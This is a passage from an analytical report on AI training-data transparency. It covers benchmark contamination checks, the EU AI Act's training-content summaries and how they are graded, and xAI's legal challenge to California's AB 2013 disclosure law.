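Wolfe acknowledges in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that Olmo 3 is less capable than the best commercial models. It does well among models of its size. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3.1 scored 78.1% on a 2025 mathematics competition, ahead of the open-weight Qwen 3 32B at 70.9%, but only 57.5% on graduate-level science questions, where Qwen scored 67.3%. Researchers cannot use Olmo to study how a model acquires an ability it lacks.

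Findings about Olmo may also not apply to other models, whose developers use different data and training methods. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed models to have more semantic duplicates in their data, because their developers collect more text and often generate reworded versions of it. This is plausible, but nobody outside those companies can check it. Findings from commercial models alone may not generalize either. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, argues that a study of GPT-5.2 alone ignores the variety of ways developers build models. A sensible compromise is to find an effect in an open model, where researchers can establish its cause, and then test whether closed models behave the same way.

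Many providers would also have legal trouble publishing their data. Web text includes copyrighted books, articles and code, and a court that allows a company to train on them may still not allow it to distribute copies. Licences that providers buy from publishers may forbid republication. The text can also contain names, addresses and medical details, which nobody can reliably withdraw once others have downloaded them.

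Ai2's FlexOlmo method, which builds a model from separate modules, is a partial solution for sensitive data. Ai2 reported in July 2026 that a Danish project was using it to combine expertise without pooling the underlying data. Outsiders still cannot search the private data for test questions.

### What a closed provider could offer instead

The simplest measure is an exact data cutoff, the date of the newest text in the training data. Researchers could then prefer questions written after that date. A provider would need to give a separate date for each stage of training, because fine-tuning data may be newer than pretraining data. These dates would take very little effort to publish and reveal little to competitors. Contamination would still be possible, since a new question may closely resemble an old one.

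A provider could also publish a decontamination report, as Qin and colleagues recommend, listing the tests it searched for, how it searched and how many matches it found. Test creators can help by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the test files and remove them. OpenAI advises developers to filter strictly for these strings, but this filtering misses questions that someone has copied without the string.

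A provider could check on request whether its training data overlaps with tests it has not considered. A researcher would submit the questions, and the provider would return the number of close matches for each without showing its data. In the Olmo study, computing the embeddings took about two days on eight processors, or roughly $770 at $2 per processor-hour. Embedding all of Olmo 3's pretraining data would cost about 100 times as much, or $77,000, and embedding a corpus five times the size, at 30 trillion tokens, would cost just under $400,000. Storage and the AI judge would add to this, but the provider could reuse the embeddings for every later test.

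Researchers would need to check the provider's answers. They could mix in some well-known passages that are almost certainly in the data and some newly written questions that cannot be. If the provider found no match for the well-known passages, or many matches for the new questions, its search would be unreliable.

A harder problem is that researchers would have to show a secret test to the company whose model they want to evaluate. They could instead send hashes, which are short codes computed from each group of words. The provider could compare these with hashes of its own data, and would struggle to reconstruct an unpublished question from them. But hashes reveal only exact matches. In the Olmo study, a search for shared sequences of 13 words or tokens found only 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. An independent body could protect both the test and the training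 data by running the full search on the provider's computers, if both sides trusted it.

The most flexible option is a search service that lets researchers look for any phrase but returns only the number of matches. OLMoTrace shows that exact search is practical on this scale, and approximate search is becoming practical too. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a fast method for data of similar size and lists 36 possibly contaminated test questions that it found and exact search had missed. A provider would probably resist this service more than the other measures. Authors could use it to check whether the data included their books, and competitors could learn which sources the company values, information it may regard as a trade secret. Limiting the service to approved researchers and a fixed number of searches would reduce both risks and still let a team check a test of a few hundred questions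 before publishing a score.

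## The European Union's required summaries of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the training content of every general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. This applies to commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini and to open ones such as Apertus. By December 2026, researchers in Dublin had found 80 of these summaries, but few would help a scientist decide whether a test score is valid.

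### Voluntary disclosure before enforcement began

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have tracked what providers voluntarily disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers on 100 indicators, such as model size and the licences for training data. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. In the latest edition it fell to 41, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), or 40, according to the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

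Part of this fall occurred because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, whose scores averaged 21.5. Without those four, the overall average would have been just under 50. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years also did worse. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

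Voluntary disclosure was therefore falling, though probably by less than the headline figure. Training data remained one of the weakest areas. IBM scored 95, so a commercial company can meet almost every indicator.

### When the duty applies

Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to publish the summary by the day they place a new model on the EU market. For models already on the market before then, they have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for some high-risk systems, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) confirmed that enforcement for general-purpose models would begin on schedule.

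The AI Office can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not check whether a provider used any particular work.

Providers will retire some older models before the August 2027 deadline. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more than six months before that deadline, so people who used them in published studies may never see a summary of the models' training data.

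### What the form asks for and what it leaves out

Providers have to use the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published in July 2025. The form's main purpose is to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright, but the Commission also wants it to help academics evaluate a model's limitations. It covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning.

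| Field | What the provider has to state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact names of the models covered, and any earlier model they modify | A separate form for each model, if the forms would be identical |
| Size | One of three bands for each kind of data (text, images, audio, video) | The exact size, and the share from each source |
| Latest date | The month and year of the newest data collected | Separate dates for each stage of training |
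| Languages | A general description, focusing on the EU's official languages | The amount of text in each language |
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" dataset, with a link | The names of all the others |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for which kinds of data | The rightsholders and the works |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones, if publicly known | Other names, which a general description can replace |
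| Crawled websites | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour; the period; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on user data, and which services supplied it | The amount and the dates |
| Synthetic data | The models on the market that generated it, and a description of any others | The amount and the prompts |
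| Other sources | A description in words | Names and sizes |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | Other filtering, including the removal of test questions |

The size bands are broad. The middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the largest dataset in it could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Open Future, a European policy group, had proposed requiring exact figures for the size and composition of the data, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting ranges. The Commission says it left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets. It asks for almost nothing about licensed data for the same reason.

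A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the provider used, so at most 33 datasets of each kind can qualify. If a model's public text datasets contain 10 trillion tokens in total, the provider has to name only those with more than 300 billion. A test with 500 questions of 1,000 tokens each is 600,000 times smaller, so the provider would not have to name it even after deliberately training on it. The provider also doesn't have to say on the form whether it searched its data for test questions. Even a perfectly completed form can therefore give only indirect evidence about contamination, through the names of datasets and websites that researchers can search themselves.

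### How researchers in Dublin grade the summaries

At first, the largest providers did not use the form. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only brief descriptions of training data with their newest models. OpenAI described GPT-5's training data in a single sentence.

A month later, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five documents to assess. Four were official summaries from small or open developers, and the fifth was a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral had not replied.

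Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works for Mozilla. They divided the assessment into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives a contact address or a link to each large dataset. A check earns 1 mark if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. More important checks have a higher weight, so the score for a group of checks is in effect

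score = Σ(weight × mark) / Σ(weight)

Both sums exclude checks that do not apply. The transparency score covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score covers whether people can find, understand and act on the document. The researchers then convert both percentages into grades from A+ to F.

AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) scored OpenAI's summary for that model at 67.8% for transparency (C+) and 47.5% for usefulness (D+). The summary's section on public datasets scored only 7.7% for usefulness, and its section on crawled websites scored 24.1%.

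The researchers count the form's optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward providers who volunteer more, so a low grade does not prove that a provider broke the law. A summary can also get a high grade even if outsiders learn little from it. Bria AI got an A for usefulness for an image model trained entirely on licensed data, about which the form calls for very little information. The grading is less independent than it could be, because one researcher scored each document and a second then checked the scores with the first.

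A single section can also have a large effect on the grade. The Swiss developers of Apertus 1.5 ticked "yes" when asked whether they had used crawlers but gave no details. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave that section 2.4% for transparency and the model 54.2% overall, a C. The paper describes the overall score as the average of the eight sections, which would be 83%, so the lab must give the crawler section far more than an eighth of the weight. The lab also gave the synthetic-data section full marks, apparently by oversight, although the developers had ticked "yes" there too and named no models. By December the lab had raised the grades to B+ and A+, presumably after a correction to the form.

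The grades are therefore a good guide to large differences between providers, but not to small ones.

### Eighty summaries and their faults

The number of summaries grew quickly as enforcement approached and began. The AI Accountability Lab knew of five in January 2026, 39 in early August and 80 by early December. It had graded 64 of the 80. The table gives a selection from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

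| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
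| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

Microsoft did better with its newer models, most of which got a C+ for transparency. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft had meant the Phi-4 document as an official summary. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta got more than a C+ for either quality. The best grades went mostly to small developers of open models. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) conclude that if small teams can complete the form properly, well-funded companies can too. That is convincing about cost, but developers that have already published their data have no secrets left to protect when they fill in the form.

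AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes recurring faults in the summaries. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a free, regularly updated archive of web pages, but did not say which releases. Outsiders therefore could not look up which pages the providers had started from. No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the form asks for the most important domains. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website owners could not tell which ones to block.

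The wording was often too vague to rely on. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content. Google published one document for a whole family of models, even though the lab thought the models differed significantly. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from the documentation that researchers use.

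### Missing summaries and official replies

The lab also lists 46 models for which it could find no summary, though it believes they need one. Fourteen are from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. Anthropic's six include Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the four Claude models whose temperature researchers can still set.

This count is the lab's preliminary judgement, and no authority has confirmed it. It may be too high, because one summary can cover several models. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab accepts that Sol might not need its own if it is based on Luna. The list also includes Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic retired three days after enforcement began. The count could also be too low. In August the lab complained that several Chinese companies had published nothing. By December it had found summaries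 from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, but Moonshot and Alibaba appear on neither list.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they were among those contacted.

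A company that ignores a formal request gets a second one and can then be fined. In early December, the lab said the AI Office's investigation was still under way. The Swiss group behind Apertus is the only developer known to have discussed its grades with the researchers. It confirmed the faults they had found in its first summary and promised to take them into account in the next.

### Three research questions about GPT-6 Astra

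OpenAI completed its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) a month after enforcement began, so the summary is a good test of what researchers can learn from a large provider. The table compares it with the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the July version of the form for Apertus 1.5.

| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
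|---|---|---|
| Was this benchmark in the training data? | No way to tell: the only dataset named is Common Crawl, without a release | Not stated, but researchers can search the named and linked datasets |
| Which languages does the data cover? | Strong English coverage, and "substantial representation" of EU and other languages | More than 1,000 languages, in 1,782 combinations of language and script |
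| What is the cutoff? | "Some data" from as late as 6 August 2026; crawling until about May 2026 | 28 April 2026 for pretraining; no date for later stages |

The problems in SWE-bench Verified, for example, come from open-source software. OpenAI states that it trained GPT-6 Astra on source code from public repositories, but it does not name them. Where the form asks for a list of domains, OpenAI gives types of website, such as "document-hosting and sharing services". A researcher therefore cannot tell whether the test problems were in the training data.

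OpenAI's answers do show two other ways test questions could have reached the model. The first is user data. Asked whether it trained on users' interactions, OpenAI answers "no" for the model and "yes" for its other services, which it says include ChatGPT and Codex. The "no" probably refers only to GPT-6 Astra, which was not yet on sale. If so, questions that researchers typed into ChatGPT could have become training data, as Balloccu and colleagues warned about earlier models. The second is synthetic data, which OpenAI generated with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models. If one of those models had memorised a test, the data it generated could have contained parts of that test. Without the form, outsiders would not have known which models to examine.

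For Apertus, a researcher can follow the links to the datasets, search them for the test and inspect the code that filtered them. The institute links to a complete list of its pretraining datasets, including the small ones that it may leave unnamed on the form. In July it had not yet released all its data and code for version 1.5, so a full search might not have been possible yet.

OpenAI's single sentence on languages would not help a linguist find out whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on much Welsh, which is not an official EU language. For Apertus, the linguist could look up the amount of Welsh in FineWeb-2, its main multilingual dataset. OpenAI could answer the same question without publishing any text by stating the number of training tokens in each language.

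OpenAI's answer on the cutoff is more useful, despite its wording. The real limit is probably 6 August 2026, because this field on the form is for the latest date. Taken literally, though, "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026" allows other data to be newer. The separate end date for crawling also shows that the newest data did not come from OpenAI's own crawler.

These dates may not be accurate for later versions. OpenAI states that its answers about the types and quantities of data also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Under the Commission's rules, a provider that trains a model on more data must update the summary within six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A researcher could therefore rely on an old cutoff date for months while testing a new version. It is safer to use only questions written after the release of the exact snapshot being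 tested.

Neither form is better in every respect. OpenAI names its crawler and three of the models that produced its synthetic data, while the July form for Apertus names no crawler and no such models. The form offers only "yes" and "no" for whether the provider has licensed data from rightsholders, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked that.

### What fuller answers would cost

Open Future argues that properly completed forms would reveal no real trade secrets, because the major providers all pretrain on roughly the same public web data and their lists of domains would therefore be almost identical. This is plausible for crawled web pages, but nobody can check it until several large providers publish their lists. It is less likely to hold for licensed or synthetic data, for which the form requires little detail anyway. If Open Future is right, the lists would do little to explain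 why two models behave differently, but researchers could still use them to check whether a website that hosts test questions was among the main sources.

Fear of lawsuits may be a stronger reason than competition for providers to withhold details of their training data. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company had scraped its users' comments to train Claude, and the lab found no list of scraped domains in Anthropic's summaries. A provider that publishes such a list may give evidence to the next company that wants to sue it. This risk suggests that large providers will not publish the lists unless the AI Office insists, though it does not excuse leaving them out, since the law's main purpose is to help rightsholders.

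Providers have a much weaker argument for keeping secret which Common Crawl releases they used, because anyone can download the archive. If a test appeared online after the latest release a provider used, researchers would know that it did not enter the training data through Common Crawl. If the test appeared earlier, they could not be certain whether it was included, because providers filter the pages before training.

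The Commission also recommends that providers voluntarily tell rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. A provider could also answer researchers who ask about the websites that host their tests, and include the date it last crawled each site. The provider would disclose far less in each answer than in a full list of the domains it scraped.

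The easiest problem to solve is that the summaries are hard to find. *Recommendations* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) proposes that the AI Office host them all on one website and that providers keep earlier versions available. Researchers need the earlier versions because an updated summary could describe different data from that used to train the model they studied. The Commission has said it will revise the form where experience shows a need. The most valuable additions for research would be a cutoff date for each training stage, a decontamination report and the number of tokens in each language.

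## xAI's lawsuit against California's training-data law

The European Commission left the exact mix of training data off its form to protect trade secrets. In the United States, a lawsuit is testing how much information about training data is a trade secret. On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over a state law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, and xAI appealed.

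### What AB 2013 requires and what three companies posted

Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems, including free ones, that were released since the start of 2022 and that Californians can use. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites, and since January they have had to do so before each release or substantial update. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces the twelve topics a summary must cover. The table groups them by their possible use in research.

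| What the summary must cover | Possible use in research |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them | Finding out whether a website that hosts test questions was a source |
| When the developer collected the data and first used it | Choosing test questions that are newer than the data |
| Any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | Learning whether the developer removed test questions |
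| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Looking for test questions passed on by another model |
| Number and types of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | Comparing the scale of two models' data |
| Whether the data include copyrighted, personal or aggregate consumer information | Judging the ethics of using the model |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Little, if the answer is general |

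The law exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence, but it has no exception for trade secrets. It sets no penalty of its own, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

AB 2013 sets no standard form for disclosures, so each company decided how much detail to give. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the results. OpenAI grouped the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and said it began collecting data around 2018. Researchers cannot tell from this which data went into a particular snapshot. xAI's summary also names broad groups, including public internet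 data and third-party material. Sokhansanj considers both Anthropic's summary and OpenAI's general, especially OpenAI's.

xAI posted its summary the day after it sued. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its request to suspend the law, the company describes the summary as a precaution that reveals no trade secrets. The dispute is therefore about how much more California could demand.

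### What makes information a trade secret

Under both California and federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors do not know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. It loses this protection once the owner publishes it. xAI points out that a new combination of public facts can also qualify, so a company's choice of websites might be a trade secret even if anyone can visit each one.

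xAI describes its precautions in detail. Employees sign confidentiality agreements and can use only the datasets they need, for as long as a project requires, and the company runs exercises that simulate security breaches. These steps look like enough to meet the secrecy condition. It is harder to show that the facts AB 2013 asks for are valuable because they are secret.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains that companies find it easier to protect specific instructions as trade secrets than general facts, because a rival can copy the instructions directly. For example, a company could disclose that it filters its data without revealing its rule for what to keep. Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for a summary as general as OpenAI's or Anthropic's to contain a trade secret.

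xAI has also weakened its position since it sued by publishing an EU summary for Grok 4.5. It can no longer claim that anything in that document is secret.

### xAI's claims

xAI argues first that its dataset information is valuable. If rivals knew its sources, they would acquire the ones they lacked. Its example is legal data, which many developers take from court websites, while others may also use less obvious sources such as Justia, a free legal website. Knowing the size of its datasets would help rivals find gaps in their own, and its cleaning methods would show which data it thinks most useful. This is convincing for an obscure or private source, but much less so for a public archive that every large developer already uses.

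From this, xAI argues that forced publication is a taking. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. xAI makes the argument in two ways:

- **Outright taking.** The value of a trade secret lies in the owner's right to exclude others from it. Publication ends that right, so California must pay, whatever the public gains.
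- **Regulatory taking.** Even if the law only restricts the property, a court should weigh the economic harm, the purpose of the law and the owner's reasonable expectations. xAI began developing its models in spring 2023, months before a legislator introduced the bill in January 2024.

Hattingh knows of no company that has ever won the outright version of this argument over a trade secret. California can also reply that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, although that reply is weaker for models released before the law existed. On the regulatory version, Hattingh argues that AI companies could not rely on a long tradition of legal protection for general summaries of training data, and should have expected a new industry to be regulated. That seems right for general summaries, but xAI would have a better case if California demanded the exact sources for Grok-1, which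 xAI released in 2023.

xAI's next claim is that the law compels speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, even when it asks only for facts. According to xAI, the law also favours some viewpoints, because it exempts security, aviation and defence systems and because its supporters hoped it would expose bias. Sokhansanj finds the argument from the exemptions weak, since a system's purpose is not a viewpoint.

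Finally, xAI argues that the law is too vague to follow. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and a company cannot tell whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". The twelve topics it lists are only a minimum. In one place the law refers to data used to "train" a system, which it defines to include testing, validating and fine-tuning. In another it refers to data used in the system's "development", which could cover much more.

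Researchers have reason to share this last complaint, because a vague duty lets companies give vague answers.

### Why the judge refused to suspend the law

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have temporarily stopped California from enforcing the law. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue, because it had complied only in part and California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But to get the injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win the case, and he found that it had not done so on any of its claims.

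Bernal found the complaint's takings claim too abstract, according to PPC Land (2026). xAI conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. It argued that the differences matter, but did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company cannot describe a secret precisely in a public complaint without revealing it, but courts can accept such details confidentially.

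Because the summaries help people decide which AI model to use, Bernal treated them as commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. Even so, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on the speech claim, since it might show that the summaries have little practical value or that the law demands more than it needs to. He rejected the vagueness claim for now, noting that the law lists its topics precisely and that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

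The ruling leaves open most of the questions that matter to researchers. It does not decide whether AB 2013 is constitutional, or whether information about training data can be a trade secret, though Bernal accepted that it might be. Nor does it decide whether the summaries from xAI, OpenAI or Anthropic satisfy the law, or how detailed a "high-level summary" has to be. Bernal also left the difference between "training" and "development" data for later. Researchers therefore cannot cite the ruling as proof that a company must answer a particular question about its data.

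### The appeal

xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as No. 26-1591. Much depends on which First Amendment test the judges apply.

| Test | When a disclosure law survives | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal, on the early record |
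| The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case on advertising | The information is factual and uncontroversial, and the duty is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | California's supporters; California also wants a lenient test |

In its opening brief in May, xAI argued that California had defended the law only by citing "consumer curiosity", and that this was not a sufficient reason to compel speech. It accused Bernal of relying on speculation that the state might later find a better reason, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). In its September reply, xAI added that rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. In a separate Supreme Court case, xAI (2026) had already argued that the Ninth Circuit's approach to compelled speech "has no limiting principle".

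California replied in July that the summaries give consumers facts that help them choose between models. "That is classic commercial speech," Bonta argued, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The state's lawyers also pointed out that xAI had still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

Several groups filed briefs in support of California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, compares the summary to a food label, which lists the ingredients without giving the recipe. The law does not require companies to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should be lenient towards laws that give the public accurate information about products.

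Two AI policy organisations and a group of AI researchers submitted the brief closest to academics' concerns. They warned that undisclosed training data can conceal benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). This is a good answer to one of xAI's main arguments, that consumers care about how a model performs, not about the data behind it, and that xAI already publishes test results for them. Test questions that leak into the training data can raise those results.

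Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' view that a broad ruling for strict scrutiny could threaten nearly any disclosure law, including newer AI safety laws in California and New York. A future law requiring changelogs or notice of a model's retirement would face the same objection, because it would also make a company publish facts. If xAI won only on vagueness or trade secrets, the damage to other laws would probably be smaller.

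The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the original case until the appeal is over, but developers still have to publish their summaries.

### Copyright and other reasons for secrecy

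The lawsuit is about what rivals could learn, but companies also have reason to worry about giving information to copyright owners. AI developers argue that training on copyrighted work without permission is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying, and the courts have not settled the question. In June 2026, thirteen authors who had lost to Meta on this question asked to appeal, arguing that judges had already answered it differently, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. In October, the judge in a case brought by music publishers against Anthropic called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

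US courts can generally award at least $750 for each registered work that is infringed, so a published list that exposed 100,000 infringed books could cost a company $75 million or more. On copyright, AB 2013 requires developers to disclose only whether their datasets include any copyrighted material. A "yes" reveals almost nothing, because most text on the web is under copyright. Authors could learn far more if the company named a dataset, because they could search it for their work.

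This creates a problem for researchers that trade-secret law does not, because any list detailed enough to show whether a test was in the training data could also show whether a copyrighted novel was. Some supporters of AB 2013 welcome this, and the Open Markets Institute counts finding potential copyright problems among the law's benefits. If the courts settled that training is fair use, companies would have less reason to hide their sources.

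Outsiders may struggle to get a full list of training data even under a court's supervision. In another copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge said this seemed "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

Providers may have other reasons not to describe their training data. A contract with a publisher can forbid them to discuss it, and a dataset's description may draw attention to personal or illegal material inside it. An exact list of crawled websites could also help attackers plant harmful text in the next model's training data, although Hattingh considers this risk a reason for disclosure, because researchers could then assess it. xAI also complains that it would have to locate and catalogue the data for every model since 2022, which gets harder as the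 models get older. A provider could avoid most of that work by recording the data while it trains the model.

### What a rival would gain from each item

Hattingh's distinction between general facts and specific instructions can help sort the information researchers want. The ranking below is based on what a rival could do with each item, because nobody outside the companies can measure their losses.

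| Item | Value to researchers | Gain to a rival | Required by AB 2013? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cutoff | They can choose newer test questions | Almost none | Yes, as the period of collection |
| List of public datasets | They can search the data for test questions | Small, since the rival can download the same data | Only as a summary of sources |
| Mixture proportions | They can study why models differ in languages or subjects | Moderate to large | No |
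| Filtering code | They can check what the provider removed | Large, since the rival can run the code at once | No, only whether and why the provider processed the data |

OpenAI has already given a cutoff date for GPT-6 Astra in its EU summary. A rival that knows the date still has to collect and prepare its own data.

A list of public datasets reveals slightly more, because it shows which ones the provider thought worth using. The provider could leave off licensed and private sources, where xAI's argument is strongest.

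Mixture proportions are more valuable because finding good ones takes many experiments. If a developer divides its training data among five sources in steps of 10 percentage points, there are 1,001 possible mixtures. Pretraining Ai2's smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on eight processors, which costs about $384 at $2 per processor-hour, so trying every mixture on a model of that size would cost about $384,000. With 20 sources there are about 20 million mixtures, too many to try. Developers use statistical shortcuts to avoid testing them all, but a published mixture would let a rival start with the proportions the developer found.

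Filtering code would help a rival even more, because it contains the exact rules, which the rival could use without further experiments. But the code that removes test questions is only one part of the filtering code. A provider could publish that part and keep its rules for judging text quality secret. Researchers could then run the published code on a new test to see whether it would catch reworded questions.

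Ai2 has released its data mixtures and code, so a closed provider's secret is worth only as much as its improvement over what anyone can download. That value also falls as methods change. A provider could publish a model's data mixture when it retires the model, often a year or more after release. This would still help researchers explain results they had already collected.

### Publication or confidential access for vetted researchers

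A company can share a trade secret without losing legal protection for it if the recipients agree to keep it confidential. xAI's employees work under such agreements. Courts use a similar arrangement in lawsuits, and xAI cites orders that protect AI training data from public disclosure, including one in a case against OpenAI. Hattingh suggests that controlled disclosure, for instance to regulators, could meet some of the public's need for information. California's AI safety law, SB 53, instead lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, as Sokhansanj explains, but researchers then get nothing in place of the removed text.

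Confidential access is best suited to mixture proportions and filtering code. A vetted researcher could inspect a filter, test it on known duplicates and publish the share it caught without disclosing the code. The researcher could also check whether a provider's public description of its data was accurate, which nobody can do from a summary alone.

Confidential access is a poor substitute for publishing a cutoff date or a list of public datasets. Thousands of researchers need those facts to choose their tests, and few would go through vetting or want to sign an agreement to learn a single date. Readers and reviewers could not check a claim based on a confidential document. The provider might also choose sympathetic researchers, or use the agreement to delay an unwelcome finding. A researcher who has seen one company's methods may later have trouble working on a competing or open model.

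A confidentiality agreement would not fully protect the provider from copyright claims, because a court can still order a researcher to hand over notes. If searches ran on the provider's computers and returned only the number of matches, the researcher would have less to hand over.

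## Access for academics and outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic

A company that decided to let researchers inspect its training data in confidence could build on existing access arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer scientists free use of their models, and since October 2026 a few evaluation organisations have worked with them on terms close to those of employees. Researchers who look for faults in commercial models often have no agreement with the provider and depend on ordinary accounts, which it can close. The table compares the four arrangements.

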